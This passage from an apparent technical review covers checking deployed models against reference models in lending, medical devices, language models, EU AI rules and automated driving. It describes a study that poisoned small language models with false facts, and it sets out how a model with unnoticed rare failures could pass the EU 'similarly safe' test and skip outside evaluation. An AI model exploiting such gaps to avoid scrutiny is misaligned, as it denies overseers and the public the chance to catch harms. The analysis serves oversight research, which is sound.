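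Fitting the data well isn't enough to qualify a tree as a reference either. Experts can't vet a million trees themselves, but they can state conditions for a program to check, such as that more debt must never raise the score. Singh and Castillo required all their models to satisfy such conditions and suggest that this may have contributed to the high agreement. Conditions based on domain knowledge might therefore make the choice of reference matter less and each reference easier to trust.

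### Combining several references

Once the lender has several acceptable references, it needs a way to combine the results. The obvious options are to give each applicant the largest, the median or the smallest of their deviations, and then look for the applicant with the highest figure. Applied to the debt tree, the income tree and the additive reference, these rules pick different applicants:

| Deviation used | Maximum | Example of an applicant who reaches it | Debt tree | Income tree | Additive reference |
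|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.60 | d = 40, i = 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Median | 0.38 | d = 40, i = 30 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Smallest | 0.15 | d = 60, i = 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Using the largest deviation across references is the safest choice for finding faults, because one good reference is enough to expose a fault, but the crudest reference tends to determine the result. Adding a reference can raise the maximum but never lower it. Adding the reference that rejects everyone would raise the maximum to 1 and hide the deviations from the other references.

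An applicant's smallest deviation is high only if f's score is far from that of every acceptable reference, so applicants who rank high on this measure deserve attention. But one reference that shares a fault with f is enough to hide that fault. A developer could exploit this by adding a close copy of f to the references, which would bring the smallest deviation close to zero for every applicant.

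The median is less sensitive to a single bad reference, and here the applicant with the largest median deviation tops none of the individual lists. Both trees give this applicant a good score, 0.8 and 0.7, while f gives 0.32. But a large deviation from only one reference does not show up in the median. The applicant at (60, 30) has the largest deviation from the income tree, 0.58, but a median deviation of only 0.09. If the income tree is the only reference that experts designed for people with modest incomes, that large deviation may be the one that matters. Also, if two of the three references are the same, the third never affects the median.

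Comparing f with the average of the references' scores is worse, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, an applicant with a debt ratio of 15 and an income of 25 gets 0.8 from the debt tree and 0.3 from the income tree. The average is 0.55, which is also f's score, so the deviation from the average is zero even though f differs from each tree by 0.25.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) point out that averaging and voting leave the underlying disagreement between models unchanged. They instead edited the predictions of 25 models until the models mostly agreed. On the income data, this reduced the rate of disagreement by 99.67%, but the average gap between the predictions and the outcomes of similar people fell by only about 5%. They explain that making models agree cannot remove a bias the models share, because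 a shared bias doesn't cause disagreement. If a lender reconciled its reference models in this way, their agreement would no longer be independent evidence that they were right.

Combining models can still help when the purpose is to choose cases for people to review. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) studied systems that pass unreliable predictions to an expert. Using several equally accurate models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that went unreviewed and required only moderately more reviews. The models could still agree on a wrong answer, which the expert might then never see.

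Sometimes the best way to combine references depends on whom an error would harm. Singh and Castillo compared four ways of using their 78 models: taking the lowest risk score for each prisoner, taking the highest, combining the models in an ensemble and picking a model at random. The lowest score gave the best balanced accuracy. Compared with their basic models, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. They justify this by the legal principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. A hospital looking for missed strokes would want the highest score instead, because a reference that took the lowest predicted risk for each patient would make the worst errors harder to see.

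Keeping the references separate is usually better for a safety review. The reviewer can list the most deviant applicants under each reference and show every reference's score next to each applicant. With three references, this takes a table of a few rows and shows which references rate each applicant as deviant.

### Finding the source of a large deviation

Before asking which model is right about the most deviant input, a reviewer should check that the input can exist. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* gives a synthetic loan example in which the method produced four rules describing where two models disagreed, and one rule covered only applicants older than 129. The researchers had shifted the ages to simulate a change in the data. If an input is impossible, the reviewer should exclude it and others like it, then run the comparison again. If the largest deviation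 hardly changes and the input that now produces it is possible, the review can continue with that input.

Next, the reviewer can change one feature slightly and see which model's output jumps. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 40 and no income, raising the ratio to 40.1 changes f's output by 0.001 and the debt tree's by 0.6. Almost all of the deviation comes from the tree's cut-off, so the tree is the first thing to question. In the income data, by contrast, moving the capital loss out of the dip changes the additive model's score abruptly, while the reference's output stays the same as long as the input remains in its leaf. A jump doesn't prove that a model is wrong, since some jumps are justified. In the mortgage data, for example, the additive model's score drops sharply when the loan exceeds 80% of the property's value, which Wei and colleagues considered consistent with domain knowledge.

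If there are enough past cases similar to the deviant input, their outcomes can help show which model is wrong. Haghighat and colleagues use a simple version of this test. They take the cases where one model's prediction exceeds the other's by more than a set amount and calculate each model's Brier loss, the average squared difference between its predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). The model with the higher loss is the one to correct on those cases.

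Suppose f gives each of 100 past borrowers a repayment probability of 0.2, the reference gives them 0.8, and 65 of them repaid. The Brier loss is 0.65 × 0.8² + 0.35 × 0.2² = 0.43 for f and 0.65 × 0.2² + 0.35 × 0.8² = 0.25 for the reference. The reference did better, so f is the first model to investigate. But the reference was wrong too, since a prediction of 0.65 would have had a loss of about 0.23. The test also needs a reasonable number of past cases, and there are often none for the most deviant inputs. Haghighat and colleagues skip any group that is too small.

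Without outcomes, the reviewer can compare f with references built from other data or knowledge. A deviation from all of them suggests a fault in f, while a deviation from only one suggests a peculiarity of that reference. Neither conclusion is certain. When only one reference disagrees with f, the others may share f's fault, and the one that disagrees may be the only correct one.

If experts find the reference too coarse, they can refine it and repeat the comparison. Suppose they split the debt tree's better leaf by income, giving 0.5 to applicants with incomes below 50 and 0.9 to the rest. The maximum deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and moves to the applicant with a debt ratio of 40 and an income of 50, to whom f gives 0.4. The experts could keep refining until no large deviation remained, but if they took each new value from f, the reference would become a surrogate of the model it was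 supposed to check. They should set the new values from domain knowledge or past outcomes, without looking at f's scores.

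## Earlier versions and approved models as references

For many deployed models, the obvious reference is the version people were already using. A hospital that updates its stroke model can compare the new release with the old one, even if both are neural networks that nobody can interpret. The reason to trust the old version is its record, which is the third ground for trust that Wei and colleagues list.

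The safety argument requires the reference to be safe on every input in the certification set, and a clean record doesn't establish that. Suppose a model has handled 10,000 typical patients without a harmful error. The true rate of such errors among similar patients is then probably below about 3 in 10,000, since a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. That doesn't rule out harmful errors on the certification set, which includes patients unlike any of the 10,000.

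### Medical devices and their predicates

US regulators have compared new medical devices with older ones since 1976. Most manufacturers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, rather than proving from scratch that it is safe. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98% of reviewed devices take this route. Nearly all the rest need premarket approval, which is more demanding.

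As Shapiro describes the test, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may use different technology, but it must be at least as safe and effective, and the new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device that passes goes into the same regulatory class as its predicate and must meet the same requirements. One that fails goes into Class III, where devices typically need premarket approval.

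This test is looser than a limit on the maximum deviation. Suppose the old stroke model misses six strokes per thousand patients and the new one misses five. By that count the new model is at least as safe, but the old model might have caught all five of the strokes it misses. A search for the inputs where the two models deviate most would rank those five patients first.

The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. *Find a Predicate Device*, an archived guide for applicants, lists three kinds of acceptable predicate: devices on the market before 28 May 1976, devices that FDA has moved to a lower class, and devices that FDA has already found substantially equivalent to another. The third kind allows chains of comparisons. At the time of the guide, almost all applicants cited a recently cleared device because technology had changed so much since 1976.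 They could also cite a device no longer on sale.

Substantial equivalence can weaken over a long chain of devices, because every comparison leaves some room for judgement and measurement error, and a series of small losses in safety can add up to a large one. If every comparison were exact and showed that each device was at least as safe as the one before it, the last device would be at least as safe as the first, however long the chain. The rules permit losses to build up, but we can't tell from the rules how often this has happened.

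A fault in an early device can also affect later devices in the chain. FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* lists a newly identified or increased risk in the predicate as a reason a new device may need clinical data. This helps with the next device, but devices that FDA cleared before anyone noticed the risk need a separate check.

AI devices add a difficulty because manufacturers may want to update them often. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe its planned changes in advance, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. FDA reviews this plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk,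 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Such a plan could limit how far each update moves from the previous version or from the version that FDA reviewed. These two limits can give very different results.

### Fixed and moving references

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples updates its model, f = 0.6 − 0.01d + 0.004i, five times. Each update reduces the debt penalty by a twelfth of its original size, which raises the score of anyone with a debt ratio of 60 by 0.05 and changes all other scores by less. The table follows one applicant with a debt ratio of 60 and an income of 75.

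| Version | Applicant's score | Maximum deviation from previous version | Maximum deviation from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Update 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Update 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Update 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Update 5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, and each update to its model raises an applicant's score by 0.05. The fourth update approves this applicant, whom the original model clearly rejected. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one sees a change of only 0.05 each time, which looks harmless. If the reviewer instead compared each version with the original and allowed a difference of at most 0.1, the third update would fail.

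If each of five updates stays within 0.05 of the version before it, the last version is at most 0.25 from the original, by the triangle inequality. The difference reaches 0.25 only if the updates keep moving the same applicants in the same direction. It can be much smaller if later updates reverse earlier ones, so comparing the last version directly with the original is better than adding up the steps. Adding them up is still useful for neural networks, because the tools that verify two networks together work best when the weights are nearly identical. Proofs for the five consecutive pairs may succeed where a single proof for the first and last versions fails, and together they guarantee the 0.25 limit.

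A moving reference is better at showing what the latest update did. Suppose the fifth update had also lowered the score of everyone without debt by 0.15. Those applicants would be at the top of the list of deviations from the fourth version, at 0.15. In a list of deviations from the original, they would rank below the applicants with heavy debts, whose deviation of 0.25 had mostly built up in earlier updates. A reviewer who looked only at the top of that second list would miss them.

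A fixed reference also becomes outdated. The lender may have reduced the debt penalty because borrowers with heavy debts repaid more often than the original model predicted. Every later comparison would then show the same justified deviation. The lender could replace the fixed reference, but only after a full review of the new version on its own evidence. Until then, the tolerance would apply to the total change since the last full review.

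Neither reference would reveal a fault that the original had and all five updates kept.

### Comparing language models by likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the likelihood of the whole text. This number is tiny for long texts, so researchers usually take its logarithm and reverse the sign, which gives the negative log-likelihood. The lower the negative log-likelihood, the more probable the text is under the model.

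Suppose model A assigns the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, while model B assigns them 0.1 and 0.2. The text's likelihood is 0.1 under A and 0.02 under B, and the negative log-likelihoods are about 2.3 and 3.9. The difference in negative log-likelihood, A minus B, is about −1.6, so the text is five times as likely under A as under B. The sign of the difference shows which model assigned the text a higher probability, and its absolute value can serve as a deviation function.

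Choosing the texts is harder. Most random strings of tokens are gibberish, and a benchmark covers only what its designers thought of. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses each model to generate its own set of texts. It samples texts whose negative log-likelihood under the model falls within a chosen low range, leaving out the very lowest values because those texts tend to repeat the same words. The program starts from random tokens and keeps changing them until the text is likely under the model. It then reweights the results so that every text in the range counts equally.

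Liu and colleagues checked the method on a task small enough to count in full, with 100 million possible inputs. They split each model's own texts by which model scored them as more plausible, giving four groups. The estimated proportions of the groups were 1 to 0.75 to 0.55 to 0.75, and the true proportions were 1 to 0.72 to 0.56 to 0.73.

One comparison used the small and medium sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on texts of 25 tokens. It took the small model's score minus the medium model's, so a negative difference means the medium model rated the text less plausible than the small one did. On texts typical of the small model, the difference ran from −3.95 to 0.15, and the medium model rated about 98% of them less plausible. On texts typical of the medium model, the difference ran from −0.15 to 2.55, and the small model rated about 99% of them less plausible. Among the texts with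 large differences, the medium model gave low ratings to the small model's texts about databases, while the small model gave low ratings to texts about media decoders and computer hardware. Comparing Llama with Llama 2 gave a similar pattern.

Suppose A is the trusted earlier version and B is the deployed model. Sampling from A produces texts that are likely under A, including some that are unlikely under B, but it rarely produces texts that are likely only under B. A reviewer who samples only from A can therefore find out what the update has unlearned, but has to sample from B to find out what it has picked up, such as a false claim or a habit of writing malicious code.

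The number of texts can also differ greatly. At 100 tokens, the medium GPT-2 had about 30 times as many typical texts that were less plausible under the small model as the small model had that were less plausible under the medium one. A sample of the same size therefore covers a much smaller share of the larger set.

There was an exception when one model was a damaged copy of the other. Liu and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights of the small GPT-2, and the original scored nearly all the texts as more plausible than the noisy copy did, whichever model they came from. They suggest that this pattern could help detect copied models. It could also help a reviewer tell whether a supposedly independent reference is a near copy of the assessed model.

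These experiments used small, old models and short texts, and sampling can establish only a lower bound on the maximum deviation. Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of harm. Two models can assign the same likelihood to a dangerous text, so the deviation is zero, and the likelihood a model assigns to a statement may not predict how the model uses it.

### Two clean references for planted misinformation

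Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied that last gap in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained language models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and then had each model play a guessing game with a board of eight cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so the pick can change only if the model's answers do.

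Checking a model trained on falsehoods requires a reference that shows how the model would have played without that training. Tian and Rizoiu trained two such references for each of two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Clean model A was trained on the same material as the poisoned model, in the same order and with the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), except that the added statements about 11 countries were true. Clean model B was trained on the same material as A, but with a different seed. They repeated the procedure three times, changing the seed and the false capitals in the poisoned model's training material, and each model played 275 boards per run.

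The table shows how much more often the poisoned model picked the false capital than each reference did, in percentage points, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | False statements per country | Increase over A | Increase over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 500 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 billion | 1,000 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 500 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Switching references moved the averages by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and all 12 runs showed an increase against both references. Single runs were less stable than the averages. For the smaller model with 1,000 false statements, the change from A to B had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, a third of the effect. A reviewer with one run and one reference would have got the direction of the effect right but could have been very wrong about its size.

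Comparing two clean models also shows how much disagreement is normal. A and B sometimes picked different cities even though both had been given only true statements. Tian and Rizoiu therefore measured the share of boards on which a clean model picked the true capital and the poisoned model picked the false one. They then subtracted the average share on which the pick changed in the same way between the two clean models. For the smaller model with 1,000 false statements, this left 8.9 percentage points with A as the reference and 11.2 with B. Without a second clean model, some ordinary disagreement would have counted as damage from the misinformation.

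The two references differed only in their seed, so their agreement doesn't show that any clean model would do. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the choice of reference matters. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. They then asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether the reported number exceeded 50 or 100. The correct number was 24. The models trained on the false posts got 86 of 96 such decisions wrong, compared with 68 for models trained on neutral text and 48 for models trained on corrected posts. The false posts therefore added 18 errors when the reference was the models trained on neutral text, and 38 when it was the models trained on corrected posts.

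### Comparing a model with its base

Developers usually make a new model by training an existing one further, so the base model is a natural reference. The comparison measures everything that the extra training changed, whatever the cause. Tian and Rizoiu separated the causes for Qwen3.5-9B, using MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. If the accuracies of the base, clean and poisoned models are a₀, a_C and a_P, then

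a_P − a₀ = (a_C − a₀) + (a_P − a_C).

The first term on the right is the effect of extra training itself, and the second is the effect of the false statements. After training on false capitals, accuracy was 4.39 points below the base model but only 0.31 points below the clean model, a difference that could be chance. After training on a false fact about the spleen, accuracy was 8.0 points below the base model and 0.21 points below the clean one. Almost all of the decline came from forgetting during further training, which also happened with true statements.

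The full 4.39-point loss matters when deciding whether to release the model, because users will notice it whatever the cause. Finding the cause requires the clean model as a reference. With only the base model for comparison, someone might blame the false statements and remove them, but most of the loss would remain.

A previous version is also useful for checking a repair. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements about some capitals with false ones, then retrained the poisoned models on the truth. The retrained models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, so the repair appeared to have worked. But their accuracy in the guessing game fell from between 81.1% and 93.5% before the repair to 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random.

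A comparison with the unrepaired version would have revealed this at once if it covered the game as well as the direct questions, but it would not have explained the loss. To investigate the cause, Tian and Rizoiu gave clean models the same retraining. These models still scored 88.4%, so the earlier misinformation contributed to the loss. With Llama and Gemma, the retraining damaged the clean models too, so the cause remained unclear.

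### Errors that related language models share

Models from one family may have inherited the same weaknesses, and a comparison between them will miss these. In the MMLU experiment, five subjects lost at least ten points after training on false capitals. Four of the five (abstract algebra, anatomy, elementary mathematics and college mathematics) lost at least as much as ten points after the unrelated training on the spleen. If a reviewer had used one of these models as the reference for the other, both would have looked similarly good at algebra, although both had become much worse at it than their common base. (The two may still have missed different questions within a subject, which a comparison of individual answers would show.)

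Shared misinformation also makes models more likely to give the same wrong answer. When the clean models in the guessing game chose wrongly, they picked the planted false capital 14% to 19% of the time, close to the one in seven expected by chance. The poisoned models picked it 33% to 37% of the time. Suppose two models independently choose wrongly on the same board. If their errors are spread evenly, they pick the same wrong city 14% of the time. If each has a 35% chance of picking the planted one, this rises to about 19%, and it would rise much further for a falsehood that both models repeated nearly every time. The deviation is zero on boards where both models pick the same wrong city.

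A previous version from the same developer is a good reference for detecting change, but it is poor at revealing old mistakes because both versions may make them. Using a model from another developer probably reduces this overlap without removing it, as mixing different language models did in the coding study by Nogueira and colleagues.

### The EU test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A European code of practice now includes a formal comparison of the most capable AI models with an earlier or related model. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's power to enforce the Act's underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according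 to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code's chapter on safety and security, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic risks" and names four that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a new model might count as similarly safe for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

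A model can serve as the "safe reference model" for a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The code assumes this for the developer's own models. For anyone else's model, it assumes this only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
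3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The second condition makes it hard to use a competitor's closed model, since outsiders rarely have its parameters. The first condition, like the American rule for medical devices, accepts products that were on sale before a certain date without the review that later ones need. But the code seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. A model that skipped parts of the full assessment because it resembled another model has not completed that assessment, so it shouldn't qualify as a reference itself. Each comparison would then be with a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025.

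The new model must meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of both general capability and capabilities relevant to that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference.

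Unlike the absolute difference, the benchmark test works in one direction only. A new model that scores far below the reference passes, because the code treats lower capability as lower risk. This makes sense for the ability to design a weapon, but less sense for the ability to recognise a disguised request for one, because a model that is worse at this could be easier to misuse. The developer has to catch such cases under the third test.

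A model that passes has fewer duties:

- Its developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to assess that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access afterwards.
- If the model passes for every risk identified, the developer doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months.
- The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's safety report. If all its models pass, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework either.

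The developer still has to identify risks, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria. Under the code, if the reference later loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or take on all the duties it had avoided.

### Less repeated work, or missed failures

The main argument for the EU test is that it saves effort where a second assessment would probably find nothing new. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of a model at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safety measures to the other two, most of the work can go into the largest. This could save considerable time, since at least 20 business days is appropriate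 for most evaluations under the code. Skilled evaluators may also be scarce, and assessing the smaller models would leave them less time for the model most likely to be dangerous.

The objection is that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in their rare failures. Suppose a new model gives dangerous help with one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, while the reference never does. A benchmark of 1,000 such requests has less than a 10% chance of including even one failure. One failure would change the score by 0.1 percentage points, which a developer could easily dismiss as negligible. Over a million such requests in real use, the model would fail about 100 times.

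Tian and Rizoiu's results show that even a frequent failure can go unnoticed in this way. After they trained Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals for the guessing game, it preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct comparisons, yet it scored only 0.31 points lower on MMLU than its clean twin. A few false beliefs barely change the score on a benchmark with thousands of questions on other matters. Averages can also hide large losses in whole subjects. Compared with a version that had received only instruction training, the model with the false capitals scored 0.46 points higher overall but 16 points lower on global facts.

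A model with a rare failure that nobody has noticed passes all three of the code's tests for similarity. A developer who knew of the failure could not claim similarity, but the two tests other than benchmarks depend on differences that the developer knows about or can foresee. The model then also avoids the outside evaluation that might have found the failure. The public loses a chance to spot it too, because the developer need not publish even a summary of the report.

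How much this matters depends on how the two models are related. The case for reduced duties is fairly strong for a smaller sibling with the same training data and safety measures, because the full assessment of the larger model probably covered most of what the smaller one can do. The case is weaker for a new version that was trained differently but gets the same scores. Its developer could spend some of the time saved by the reduced duties looking for the inputs on which the two models differ most, using texts sampled from both.

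## Local reference models: rules that hold in one kind of situation

Stroke scores, credit trees and earlier versions of a language model return an output for any input, so a reviewer can compare another model with them across a whole certification set. Nobody has written a readable driving model that covers every road, weather condition and mix of traffic, but simple rules exist for particular situations. For example, Wei and colleagues give the rule that a car should stop or turn when there is an obstacle in front of it. They suggest that such rules could help people check a deployed model in challenging situations, though they did not try this.

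A local reference model describes the behaviour expected in a region R, which is a set of situations within the certification set. The comparison works as before but searches only R. A small maximum deviation is evidence of safety only inside R. If R is a box and both models have a simple structure there, the exact methods for trees and additive models still work.

### Local surrogates and robustness tests

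Suppose an automated car has a fault and never brakes when another car pulls in front of it. A local surrogate, fitted to imitate f near one input, would learn the rule "don't brake". It would be perfectly faithful to f, so it would not reveal the fault. The car would also pass a robustness test, which checks only whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, because it doesn't brake at a gap of 20 metres or at 19.9. A local reference model with the rule "brake" would expose the fault.

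People also choose the regions for different reasons. With a surrogate, they look for a neighbourhood where a simple model can match the black box. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) showed in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that this is difficult. They studied LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to random inputs and gives more weight to those near the case it is explaining. The linear model often followed the overall shape of the black box's decision boundary instead of the part nearby. Sampling around the closest point on the boundary raised average fidelity on a credit dataset from 0.67 to 0.85.

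The region of a local reference should not depend on f. A car that pulls in 20 metres ahead creates the same problem however the automated car responds. If a reviewer drew the region around only the situations in which f already followed the rule, the comparison would show no violations.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Vehicle regulators already use local references. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle standards that dozens of countries apply. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways until they ask the driver to take it back. In its amended form, it allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and an annex helps to decide what is preventable in three kinds of situation:

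- **Cut-in:** another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the automated car.
- **Cut-out:** the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, revealing a slower or stationary one.
- **Deceleration:** the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

For these situations, UNECE provides two models of a competent and careful driver. Each takes a few numbers describing how the situation begins, such as both vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways. If the model driver avoids a crash in simulation, the situation counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid the crash too. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how to repeat this for many combinations of numbers to map where the model driver crashes. The automated system should crash in fewer of those combinations.

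Model 1 represents a driver who either brakes hard or does nothing. In a cut-in, the driver ignores the other car as long as its centre stays within 0.375 metres of its lane's centre, since cars normally wander that much. Once the other car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under two seconds. Deceleration then reaches 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

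With small changes, the same driver model also handles cut-outs and sudden braking. For sudden braking, the 0.4 seconds start when the car ahead decelerates at more than 5 m/s². In UNECE's simulations, Model 1 can avoid a collision even when the car ahead brakes at 1 g, if Model 1 was following two seconds behind.

Model 2 brakes in proportion to the risk. It first checks whether the other car is on course to enter its path, then calculates two risk measures between 0 and 1. The critical measure concerns an imminent collision. For a car travelling at a steady speed and closing at v metres per second, it rises above 0 when the gap falls below 0.75v + v²/8 and reaches 1 at 0.75v + v²/12. The first term is the distance closed during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and the second is the distance needed to brake at 4 or at 6 m/s². The proactive measure responds at longer distances because it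 allows for the possibility that the other car will brake hard. The model driver's deceleration is

- 4 × the proactive measure, if the critical measure is 0;
- 4 + 2 × the critical measure, otherwise.

Gentle braking therefore begins well before an emergency. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* presented this model as an alternative to the all-or-nothing drivers in the original regulation. As *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) explains, careful people slow down early to avoid emergencies, and a model driver that does the same leaves far fewer situations classed as unpreventable. Adding it to the regulation therefore raised the standard for automated cars. (Whether either model brakes as careful people really do is a separate question, which researchers have tested on near-crashes.)

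### A cut-in worked through

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car doing a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h) pulls into its lane. The closing speed is 10 m/s. To find the gap Model 1 needs, we start timing when the other car leaves its 0.375-metre zone and add up the distance closed at each stage.

| Stage | Duration | Distance closed | Closing speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
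| Recognising the risk and reacting | 1.15 s | 11.5 m | 10 m/s |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m | 7.7 m/s |
| Full braking | 1.0 s | 3.9 m | 0 |

The total is about 21 metres. If the other car leaves its zone 18 metres ahead, Model 1 hits it at a closing speed of about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). At 25 metres, it avoids the collision by four metres.

A local reference needs an exact definition even when the idea behind it is simple. The second result, for example, depends on when the model driver checks the time to collision. According to *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024), the check comes after the 1.15 seconds have passed. By then the gap has shrunk from 25 to 13.5 metres and the time to collision is 1.35 seconds, so the driver brakes immediately. If the 1.15 seconds started only when the time to collision fell below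 two seconds, the driver would start reacting at 20 metres, one metre too late, and would hit the other car even if that car had pulled in 100 metres ahead.

Since Model 1 avoids the collision from 25 metres, the automated system should too, but it can brake differently. If it reacts within 0.2 seconds, it still has 23 metres left, and a steady deceleration of about 2.2 m/s² is enough, ignoring the short time the brakes take to build up. A reviewer comparing decelerations would find a difference of more than 5 m/s² and might fault the system for braking more gently than the reference.

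From 18 metres, Model 1 classes the collision as unpreventable, so a crash there would not show that the system is worse than this driver. But the same fast system could avoid it by braking at about 3.1 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop. Under the regulation, automated systems should prevent some collisions that a person couldn't, and they must avoid any collision that they can safely avoid without causing another. Even so, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that a duty to avoid preventable collisions implies that some risk will remain.

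In the same cut-in, Model 2 calls for a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s² if the other car pulls in 70 metres ahead, while Model 1 doesn't brake until the gap has shrunk to 20 metres, and then brakes hard. At 25 metres, Model 2 calls for 4 m/s², which would be enough to avoid the collision. At 18 metres, it calls for about 5 m/s². Whether that avoids the collision depends on how early Model 2 detected the other car moving sideways, because it can respond before that car leaves the zone.

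### Rules for aircraft collision avoidance

The driving case requires a simulation because a reviewer can't tell from a single braking command whether the cars will touch. For other systems, such as the small collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues pruned, a reviewer can apply a local rule directly to the model's output. Each of these networks receives five numbers: the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It advises the pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or not to turn.

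A local rule for this network might be that it should advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. An expert can translate "close" and "approaching from the left" into ranges for the five numbers, so the region is a box. A verifier can then try to prove that the network follows the rule at every point in the box, including points nobody has simulated.

This rule is stricter than safety requires. In some parts of the box, a weak right turn might be enough to keep the aircraft apart, so advising one may be harmless even though it breaks the rule. The driving models are too lenient. They excuse some collisions that a fast system could avoid, so a collision they excuse may still point to a fault.

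### Who draws the boundary, and what lies outside it

Several parties decide which situations an automated car has to handle. UNECE defines the three situation types and the driver models. Within the limits of the regulation, the manufacturer declares the conditions its system is designed for, such as road type, weather and speed. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe, analysts use data on real traffic to decide which speeds, gaps and other values are reasonably foreseeable, and the limits depend on how much risk the analysts will accept. Wei and colleagues want a broader certification set that includes even very unlikely inputs.

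A manufacturer has some incentive to draw the boundary so that the hardest situations fall outside it. A narrow boundary can still be legitimate if the car will not drive outside it. Reviewers should therefore check whether the car detects the boundary as well as how it behaves inside it.

Rules that look comprehensive can also leave gaps between them. Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if certain conditions are met, including that the other vehicle keeps its speed. It also requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in closer than the minimum following distance. Neither rule therefore covers a vehicle that cuts in close and then brakes hard. UNECE acknowledges that the system may not avoid every collision in conditions outside its specific rules, but forbids the system from switching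 itself off or unreasonably changing its control strategy in those conditions.

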